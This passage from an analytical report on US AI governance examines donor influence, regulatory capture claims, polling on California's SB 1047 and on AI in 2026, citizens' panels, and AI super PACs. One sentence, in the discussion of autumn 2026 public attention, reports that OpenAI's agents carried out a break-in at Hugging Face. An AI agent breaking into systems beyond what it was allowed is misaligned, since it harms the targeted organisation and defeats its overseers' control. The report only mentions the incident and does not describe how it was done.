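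New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois law will require the annual independent audits that California dropped, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

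## Does the focus on catastrophe serve AI companies or crowd out present harms?

Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, which counts against critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe serve the industry. Some of these critics argue that talk of extinction takes up legislators' limited attention and leaves bias, invasions of privacy and harm to workers unregulated. Others argue that licences and safety duties would protect the leading companies, some of which have close ties to the donors. Either argument could be true without the other, since a licensing law could entrench OpenAI and still leave Congress plenty of time to legislate on privacy.

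### How one danger could push out another

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees talk of existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) as a way to crowd out other discussion so that nothing changes now. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, editors at the journal *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks.

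Warnings of catastrophe displace work on AI's present harms only if they make catastrophe seem more urgent to legislators, who then move hearings and staff time to it from those harms rather than from unrelated subjects. Bills that would otherwise have passed must also fail or shrink. Venkatasubramanian's view that Congress may act only once on technology makes such displacement plausible. But warnings can also increase the total attention that AI gets. If a committee goes from four hearings on bias to eight on bias and four on extinction, bias gets twice as many hearings even though its share of the committee's AI work falls.

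*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes another way the focus on catastrophe can serve AI companies, one that would work even if attention to future risks did not reduce attention to present harms. A company that talks about existential risk can appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on the products it sells now, along with awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. The talk also makes its technology sound powerful, which helps it recruit staff and attract investors. The paper adds that academics and campaigners can serve these corporate interests without meaning to, so the donors' sincerity is not a complete defence. It does not measure any of these benefits.

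### What headlines about extinction did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

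The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants. The one in May had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the one in June had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected participants' ratings, with significance adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
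| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction without making them reliably less worried about anything else. The one result that supports the critics, the drop of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

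The experiments cannot rule out that warnings about catastrophe displace attention to present harms in Congress. Participants could rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but a committee has limited time for hearings. Participants also read a few headlines in one sitting, while a senator may hear the same warning from her own staff for years. And a fellow or a think tank can change a bill without changing public opinion.

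Warnings of catastrophe may not have engaged the public much anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, but that concern rose when people heard about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What legislators worked on

A study of early Senate hearings partly supports the critics. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, and concluded that they sidelined current harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. But Leach blames the industry's talk of enormous benefits, unstoppable technology and rivalry with China, which several senators repeated. Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development as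 something that would not happen. Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns. Leach sorted statements by theme and did not count the hours spent on each kind of harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, including bills, laws and executive orders. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had classified each document by the risks it addressed. A document can appear in more than one row of the table.

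| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
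| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Federal documents mention both privacy and fraud more often than any of the catastrophic risks. They mention discrimination less often than weapons and mass harm, which fits Raji's fear. They rarely mention harm to workers, but they also rarely mention an AI that pursues goals of its own, the danger most closely associated with the donors, so it is hard to argue that this danger crowded out concern for workers. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions about who gains and who loses from AI are hard to agree on, which may better explain the neglect.

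These figures measure attention, so a bill that died in committee counts the same as a law. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without the donors. The documents come from an archive kept by CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, so a count from another archive would be useful.

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has, and very few of the state laws concern catastrophe. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), only California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones. MultiState.ai's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* puts the 2025 total lower, at 144, and counts 67 of those laws as deepfake laws. In the first half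 of 2026, states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) also describes a 74-page Connecticut law that covers employment decisions.

But many of these laws are narrow. Only 28 of the laws MultiState.ai counted in 2025 put duties on private companies, and most of those applied to a particular industry or use. Broad protection against discrimination by algorithms suffered what Babwah Brennen calls a "near total collapse" in 2026, and the main loss was in Colorado.

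### How Colorado lost its discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination when they used AI in decisions on hiring, loans and housing. Almost as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed it, he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns (The Colorado Sun, *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026). Two attempts at a compromise failed in 2025, and the legislature postponed the law.

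In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law. The Justice Department then asked to join the case, the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). In May the legislature replaced the law by votes of 57–6 and 34–1. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, but from January 2027 it will require companies to tell people when AI helps make decisions it covers about them and to give them a chance to appeal.

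The Colorado Sun attributes none of this to fears of extinction. Pressure from business and the federal government is enough to explain it, and federal pressure probably affected other states too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may partly explain why states then moved towards child safety.

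xAI's conduct should still trouble the donors' defenders. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and xAI later sued to stop a law against discrimination. One example does not establish a strategy, but it fits the pattern Bristow and colleagues describe, in which a company's leader supports rules on catastrophe while the company resists rules on the harm its products may do now.

A bargain in Congress could also displace protections against present harms. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules for frontier models and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would leave much of the states' legislation intact, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). A broader version of that trade, in which Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk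 in exchange for overriding state protections, would bring about what Myers West fears more directly than any speech about extinction could. The three major proposals in Congress by early December would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### When a safety rule protects the largest companies

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would strengthen existing monopolies. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, disagreed, writing that rules for frontier models burden companies that already have vast resources, and so help startups and independent researchers whose less dangerous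 systems fall outside the rules.

Who is right depends on how much of the cost is fixed and where the rule starts to apply. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the lawyers, auditors and security staff needed to comply cost $20 million a year regardless of the company's size.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million |
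|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Raji is right about a rule that covers every company, because the small company would probably not survive it. With the threshold, Levine is right about the small company. But the middle company, which is best placed to challenge the leader, still pays about 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. A cost proportional to company size would give the leader much less of an advantage.

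The effect on newcomers also depends on what the threshold measures. SB 1047 would have applied to a model that cost more than $100 million to train, so a well-funded newcomer could have faced the full duties before it earned any revenue. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, which gives a newcomer time to grow. A licence requirement can be harder on newcomers than either, because they have to wait for permission and established companies can lobby the agency that grants it. No threshold protects a startup that builds on another company's free model if the rules lead that company to stop releasing it.

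AI companies have taken conflicting positions on regulation, which complicates the charge of capture. By 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, but in June of that year Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". OpenAI opposed early state efforts to regulate frontier models, then endorsed the Illinois bill. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that a few large states can set a standard which the rest of the market follows. A large company might act this way if it would rather have no rules but prefers one set to several.

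### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the capture argument on October 14, 2025, when he replied to a post by Clark on X and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

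Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei then published a statement about the company's work with the government. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued for a national standard, which is odd if the company depends on a regulatory frenzy in the states, as alleged. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance, and that Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who first backed TechCongress, sided with Anthropic.

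Sacks's claim about the states is weak. Nearly half the state AI laws that MultiState.ai counted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes, and Anthropic is unlikely to have been behind those laws. Anthropic did support SB 53, but that law's main duties do not apply to startups.

A better version of the charge is that a law requiring what a company already does costs that company little and makes its rivals catch up. Anthropic already had a safety policy, so SB 53 probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor without one. Anthropic would gain from this even if it supported the law for entirely public-spirited reasons.

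Sacks, who had left office by then, repeated the accusation in August 2026 on the podcast he co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker's account is hearsay, and Amodei responded to it on X.

Alarm about AI has also caused problems for Anthropic. Curi and Caputo report that White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Curi and Caputo also describe attacks by Trump's allies as a worry for investors as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been trying to persuade people of AI's benefits, which they would have little reason to do if fear were simply good marketing.

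### The donors' ties to the companies

Suspicion of the donors themselves rests largely on ties that Bordelon listed in October 2023. The table describes them as they stood then.

| Person or organisation | Tie to an AI company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Levine said the grant supported safety work and bought no shares |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | He pledged all returns to his philanthropic work |
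| Luke Muehlhauser, senior programme officer for AI policy at Open Philanthropy | Held one of Anthropic's four board seats, which he has since left | Levine said he had no financial interest in the company |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and former chief executive | Married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a former roommate of Dario Amodei | Anthropic declined to comment on its ties to Open Philanthropy |
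| Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND | Joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 | RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts and called him financially disinterested |

Moskovitz also had ties to OpenAI through Asana, the software company he founded and led. Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

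Anthropic's planned share listing makes its early investors' stakes more important, because a public market would make it easier for those who still hold shares to sell them. Curi and Caputo wrote in September 2026 that people expected the listing to set a record. Moskovitz said in 2023 that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of powerful AI. But his pledge to give away the returns does not determine who holds or votes the shares before they are sold. Even if he keeps the pledge, a rule that raised Anthropic's value could increase the budget of people who had argued for the rule.

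### Would giving up the shares answer the critics?

If the donors gave up every financial interest, they would answer only the part of Tim Stretton's objection that concerned financial gain. They would not satisfy Raji, who objects to how the donors' ideas affect the agenda and the market. Those effects would be the same if no donor had ever owned part of an AI company. David Skaggs's comparison with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee does not depend on profit either, because people support that group mainly out of conviction.

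Conviction can lead a donor to favour a particular company. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway may want the most careful developer to stay ahead, and may judge a rule partly by whether it slows that developer or its rivals. Moskovitz's explanation of his investment is similar. Friendship and marriage could have a similar effect, since it is easier to trust a company when you know the people who run it. Shareholding records would not show any of these influences.

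A donor can at least measure and sell a financial interest, but nobody could reasonably ask donors to give up their beliefs. The critics also have convictions and sympathetic donors. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts that included reducing AI's present harms.

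## Did the public want the rules that these donors supported?

The bypass charge includes the claim that donor-backed policy doesn't match what the public wants. Polls are the obvious way to check this, but the check can easily go wrong. When SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom in September 2024, its supporters could cite a poll with 78% in favour and its opponents could cite one with 28%, although each pollster had questioned more than a thousand people.

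### Four polls on one bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047 several times. It has ties to the AI-risk donors, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant for it in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the questionnaire from AIPI's July poll. After critics objected to the wording of such polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

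The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll from the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives its wording. The 78% comes from *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group whose California arm co-sponsored the bill.

| Sponsor | Sample | Dates in 2024 | Words from the question | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
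|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 1,000 Californians | July 9 | Developers must "conduct safety tests" | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | August 9–12 | "small startup companies" could face "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | September 11–13 | A company "must add reasonable safeguards" | 78% | 12% | 10% |
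| AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | September 13–14 | The bill "could cause centralization of power within the AI industry" | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The poll results matched the positions of the groups that commissioned them. The American Prospect reported that a May 2024 poll by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, also a sponsor of the bill, found 77% support. Two more AIPI polls in August found 65% and 70%. The first of those came within days or weeks of the Chamber's poll but found support among Californians 37 points higher, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

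The Chamber's question gave people several reasons to oppose the bill and none to support it. Its figure for fines had some basis, because the bill's penalties for a $100 million model could run to tens of millions of dollars, but no small startup trains such a model. The previous question had also primed people against the bill by telling them that experts expected AI to create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, when the state had only about 18 million jobs in total. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came directly from the bill. Scott Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

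The YouGov question had the opposite fault. It described power cuts and biological weapons, said that companies would have to guard against them, and included no objections. A follow-up asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option, which produced the figure of 80% for signing. The sample was national, so most respondents could not have voted for or against Newsom.

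AIPI's July question was fairer than either because it gave both sides' arguments. But it introduced the bill as applying to companies that "did not take appropriate precautions", wording that favored the bill because few people oppose such precautions.

The poll written with Ball is the most useful of the four. Its question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and included the objection that the bill would harm open-source AI and so concentrate power in a few companies. Support was still 62%. Later questions gave more space to opponents' views, and the lead shrank. After hearing fuller arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%.

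### Why people answer questions about bills they have never heard of

Political scientists have distrusted polls on obscure issues for decades. Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many people with no real view on an issue will answer survey questions about it anyway, and may answer differently the next time. George Bishop and colleagues later asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion. John Zaller explained such answers by arguing that people form them on the spot from whatever considerations are on their minds. If the subject is an obscure state bill, most of those considerations will come from the question itself.

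AIPI's July questionnaire contains good evidence that this happened with SB 1047. Although 59% supported the bill when they first heard it described, only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, with 15% against and 38% unsure. Both questions offered "not sure" as an answer, so that option alone cannot explain the drop. Telling a legislator how to vote may feel like more of a commitment than approving a description.

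Three questions later, respondents were asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. This time the reported answers did not include "not sure", and 60% chose "just right". So a good number of people who could not say whether the bill should pass still judged how strict it was.

People also tend to agree with proposals described as safety measures. In the same poll, 74% supported safety measures for advanced AI models, but only 53% supported creating the Frontier Model Division that would have overseen compliance. Only 13% opposed the division. The rest didn't know, which is reasonable for people who had just learned of the proposal.

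Nearly half of voters (47%) said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely. AIPI acknowledged at the time that AI was not a prominent political issue.

Even on the simpler question of who should regulate AI, the answers depended on the wording. The Chamber found that 51% preferred the federal government and 25% the state. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, 47% said yes and 34% wanted only federal rules. Both results are believable, since many people would presumably like Congress to act but accept a state law if it doesn't.

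### What the polls can still tell us about SB 1047

Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, called the July result a "decisive public mandate". That is much too strong for a bill on which 38% could not say how their legislators should vote. The polls support the more modest conclusion that most Californians would probably have approved of something like SB 1047 if somebody had explained it to them fairly. Ball had every reason to put the best objections into the September question, and a majority of Republicans (53%) still backed the bill. The Chamber could not get a majority against it even with such a loaded question.

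A cleaner test would have randomly assigned people in one large sample to answer AIPI's question, the Chamber's or the one written with Ball. The existing polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, and the legislature amended the bill between July and September. But nothing in them suggests that the public opposed the bill. If the standard is whether policy matches public opinion, Newsom's veto did worse than the sponsors' bill, although agreement after the fact doesn't mean the public authorised anyone to act.

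### Firmer opinions by 2026

By 2026 pollsters were asking much broader questions about AI, and the results were far more consistent. A common question was whether AI was developing too fast. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said it was. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% in a February Pew survey, with 16% unsure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, using a version of the question for which no respondents are listed as undecided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults.

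These four results fall within about 11 points of each other, though the pollsters, wording and months differed. The SB 1047 results were spread over 50 points. People seem to have a real opinion about the pace of AI, whereas most had to make one up about the bill.

Most Americans also think the government should do more. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of both parties, and 12% wanted less. Weingarten's *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds held that view in a University of Pennsylvania survey.

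In 2024, 58% of Americans worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far, according to much-quoted Pew figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Bevan's article presents this as a judgement on what the government had already done, but someone could easily worry about what a government will do without condemning its record.

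Poll answers are more informative when the question mentions a cost. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% thought it important to have "guardrails" for AI, but we learn little from this because supporting "guardrails" doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. It also found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Of the 2026 results, this is the closest to what the AI-risk donors want, although the question doesn't mention licences, liability or lost jobs.

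TechNet, a technology trade group, found in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that 55% of registered voters were optimistic that AI tools would improve their lives. When Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, only 23% expected a positive effect, but they could also choose "equally positive and negative" (27%) or "not sure" (19%). People can also like the AI tools they use now and still worry about where the technology is going.

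### Extinction against jobs and electricity bills

People can want AI rules without sharing the donors' priorities. The poll that supporters of strict rules quote most, Politico's from September 2026, found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The poll therefore shows a majority who are alarmed only if those who chose "moderate" are counted as alarmed.

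In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that the pause option included a reason, that AI was already good enough. Someone tired of chatbots could choose that option without considering extinction. The London firm Public First, which has no obvious connection to the American campaign group Public First Action, ran the poll from September 13 to 15, immediately after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

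Polls give mixed evidence on whether the public shares the donors' central fear. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose between dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm autonomously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

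The public seems to care about jobs at least as much as about keeping AI under human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reported that voters who had to choose were more worried about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. The foundation was in line for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, so at least one recipient published a finding its donors might not have liked. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll that let people rate every goal as important. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation.

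Navigator Research asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. These results are hard to use because "safety and security" grouped AI threatening humanity with scams and cyberattacks, so someone worried only about scams would count as backing the donors. Harm to children had no category of its own. The nearest was "society", which covered fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn. Higher energy costs were also on the list but did not make the top three.

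Electricity bills may have had more political force than that ranking suggests, because people can oppose a particular data centre in their own town. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about 60% supported limits on new data centres. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important one. A vote against a data centre is only weak evidence of support for testing frontier models, so AI safety campaigners shouldn't count it as support for their policies.

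AI as a whole became a much bigger issue for Americans during 2026. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that only 7% put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Even in October, AI was only level with crime and taxes, and far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose.

### Did the donors follow public concern or create it?

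AIPI says openly in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* that the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill that role and press lawmakers to act. Measuring opinion while trying to shape it can lead to a circular argument. A donor pays for a group that promotes a fear, the group runs a poll that mentions the fear, and legislators then hear that the public demands action. The Chamber did much the same in reverse when it got its poll result into a Politico newsletter before publishing the question.

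The longest series of comparable answers comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the shares who said "more concerned":

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

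Nearly the whole rise in public concern happened in about eight months. The AI-risk donors were active in those months, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in the middle of them. But ChatGPT had launched only two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and millions of people then tried it, so the timing fits either donor influence or people's own experience with AI. Coefficient Giving later doubled its AI commitments between 2024 and 2025 while measured concern stayed flat, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that donors' money drives public concern.

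Concern about AI kept rising among adults under 30, which the overall average does not show. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of them were now more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. It also found that 73% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

Whether donors manufactured the public's unease about AI is better judged by what people worry about than by how many worry. If donors had manufactured it, one would expect it to look more like their own. Pew found that job loss was already a leading reason for concern in 2021. In 2024, AIPI wrote that public discussion had been mostly about jobs and that AIPI itself would concentrate on catastrophe and extinction instead. Two years later, voters still leaned towards the economic worry when they had to choose.

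The donors may have had more to do with the surge in attention in the autumn of 2026. The organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in and publicised the resignation at Anthropic included several that the donors fund. But philanthropy played no part in the break-in itself, which OpenAI's agents carried out, and Amodei and Trump could both make news without help. Forlini suggests that anti-AI sentiment grew while officials were attacking effective altruism, which would mean that the administration also publicised the subject. The single poll cited for this can't show a change over time.

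The donors probably did not create the public's general unease about AI, but they probably did a good deal to turn it into particular proposals, such as testing and incident reports for the largest models, which few members of the public would have thought of. They also appeal to that unease. Brad Carson, who helped launch the Public First super PAC, told Bloomberg that voter sentiment was on the PAC's side and cited polling in which more than 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

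Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of extinction headlines only immediately after people read them. A campaign group could get better evidence by advertising only in randomly chosen areas and surveying the same people, in those areas and elsewhere, before the campaign and again months later. Researchers could also compare how fast concern rose in the United States and in countries where these donors spend little. If it rose just as fast in those countries, ChatGPT and the news would be a more likely cause than the donors' spending.

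### Citizens who hear both sides first

Ordinary polls measure what people think without preparation, while deliberative methods are meant to show what they would think after learning about a subject and debating it. The organisers choose participants at random, so that the group roughly resembles the population, and give them balanced briefing material. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. In a deliberative poll, they fill in the same questionnaire before and after, so researchers can measure any change in their views. A citizens' panel usually writes recommendations instead.

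Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid for a large exercise of the first kind in October 2023. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run it, with 1,545 participants from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Majorities were willing to let a chatbot behave like a human, or draw on a user's past conversations, provided that users knew about it. Those answers are useful to a company designing a chatbot, but Meta had not asked whether a law should make it liable for a catastrophe, and participants could hardly raise that question themselves, however good the discussion.

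Panels on public policy have been smaller. The British campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They followed the experts' discussions for several days, then recommended a global body to govern AI and a system in Britain that would give citizens a central role. In early 2024, Belgium's government invited 60 randomly selected people to spend three weekends on the European Union's approach to AI. Neither panel had to decide on a bill as specific as SB 1047.

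As a remedy for the bypass charge, this approach has one clear advantage over the 2024 polls. A participant who has spent a weekend on a bill is unlikely to support it merely because the question mentioned safety. A hundred Californians could have heard from both Ball and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, learned what the bill would cost a startup, and said whether they still wanted it. If they had turned against it, the sponsors' 77% would have looked like very weak evidence of public support.

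But whoever sets the question keeps much of the power that critics object to. If an AI-risk donor paid for a panel of a hundred people on how California should prevent an AI catastrophe, the panel would probably recommend some way of preventing one. If the same people were asked what the state should do about AI, they might spend their weekend discussing electricity bills and children's chatbots. An AI company could pay for a panel on how to keep the state's lead in innovation and get a different answer again. A funder can also influence the result through the briefing papers and the choice of experts, even if nobody says anything false.

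The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball suggests a partial solution. Opponents could jointly write the question and the briefing papers, and each side could choose half the experts. Participants should also be free to say that the subject is the wrong one. Public money would be better than a donor's, but a government panel would face suspicion too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Navigator Research's survey, respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI, with 48% picking them. Donor-funded think tanks describe their staff in those terms, but Navigator did not ask whether people would still call an expert independent after learning who paid the expert's salary.

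Even a well-run panel gives only sixty people a real opportunity for influence, and everyone else has to trust that those sixty thought as they would have. A panel also doesn't reveal who paid a senator's fellow or who drafted the bill. Panels take time, too, and SB 1047 changed so much between May and August that a panel in the spring would have judged a different bill. The best time for one would have been in 2023, when Wiener had published only a statement of his aims and the sponsors had not yet chosen an approach. Legislators could then have asked ordinary Californians which dangers from AI they most wanted a law to address.

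## What changed when the money moved into elections?

Fellowships, think-tank reports and sponsored bills are ways to influence legislators who already hold office. In the 2026 midterms, donors on both sides of the argument over AI rules also tried to influence who got elected. By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million supporting and opposing candidates for Congress, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which Gage (2026) cites in *The AI Factions*.

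### Two networks and their allies

The industry's side organised first. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026). The super PAC passes most of its money to two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the model to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a huge fund for the 2024 elections to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't.

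Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action a few months later to counter it. The group is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First backs both.

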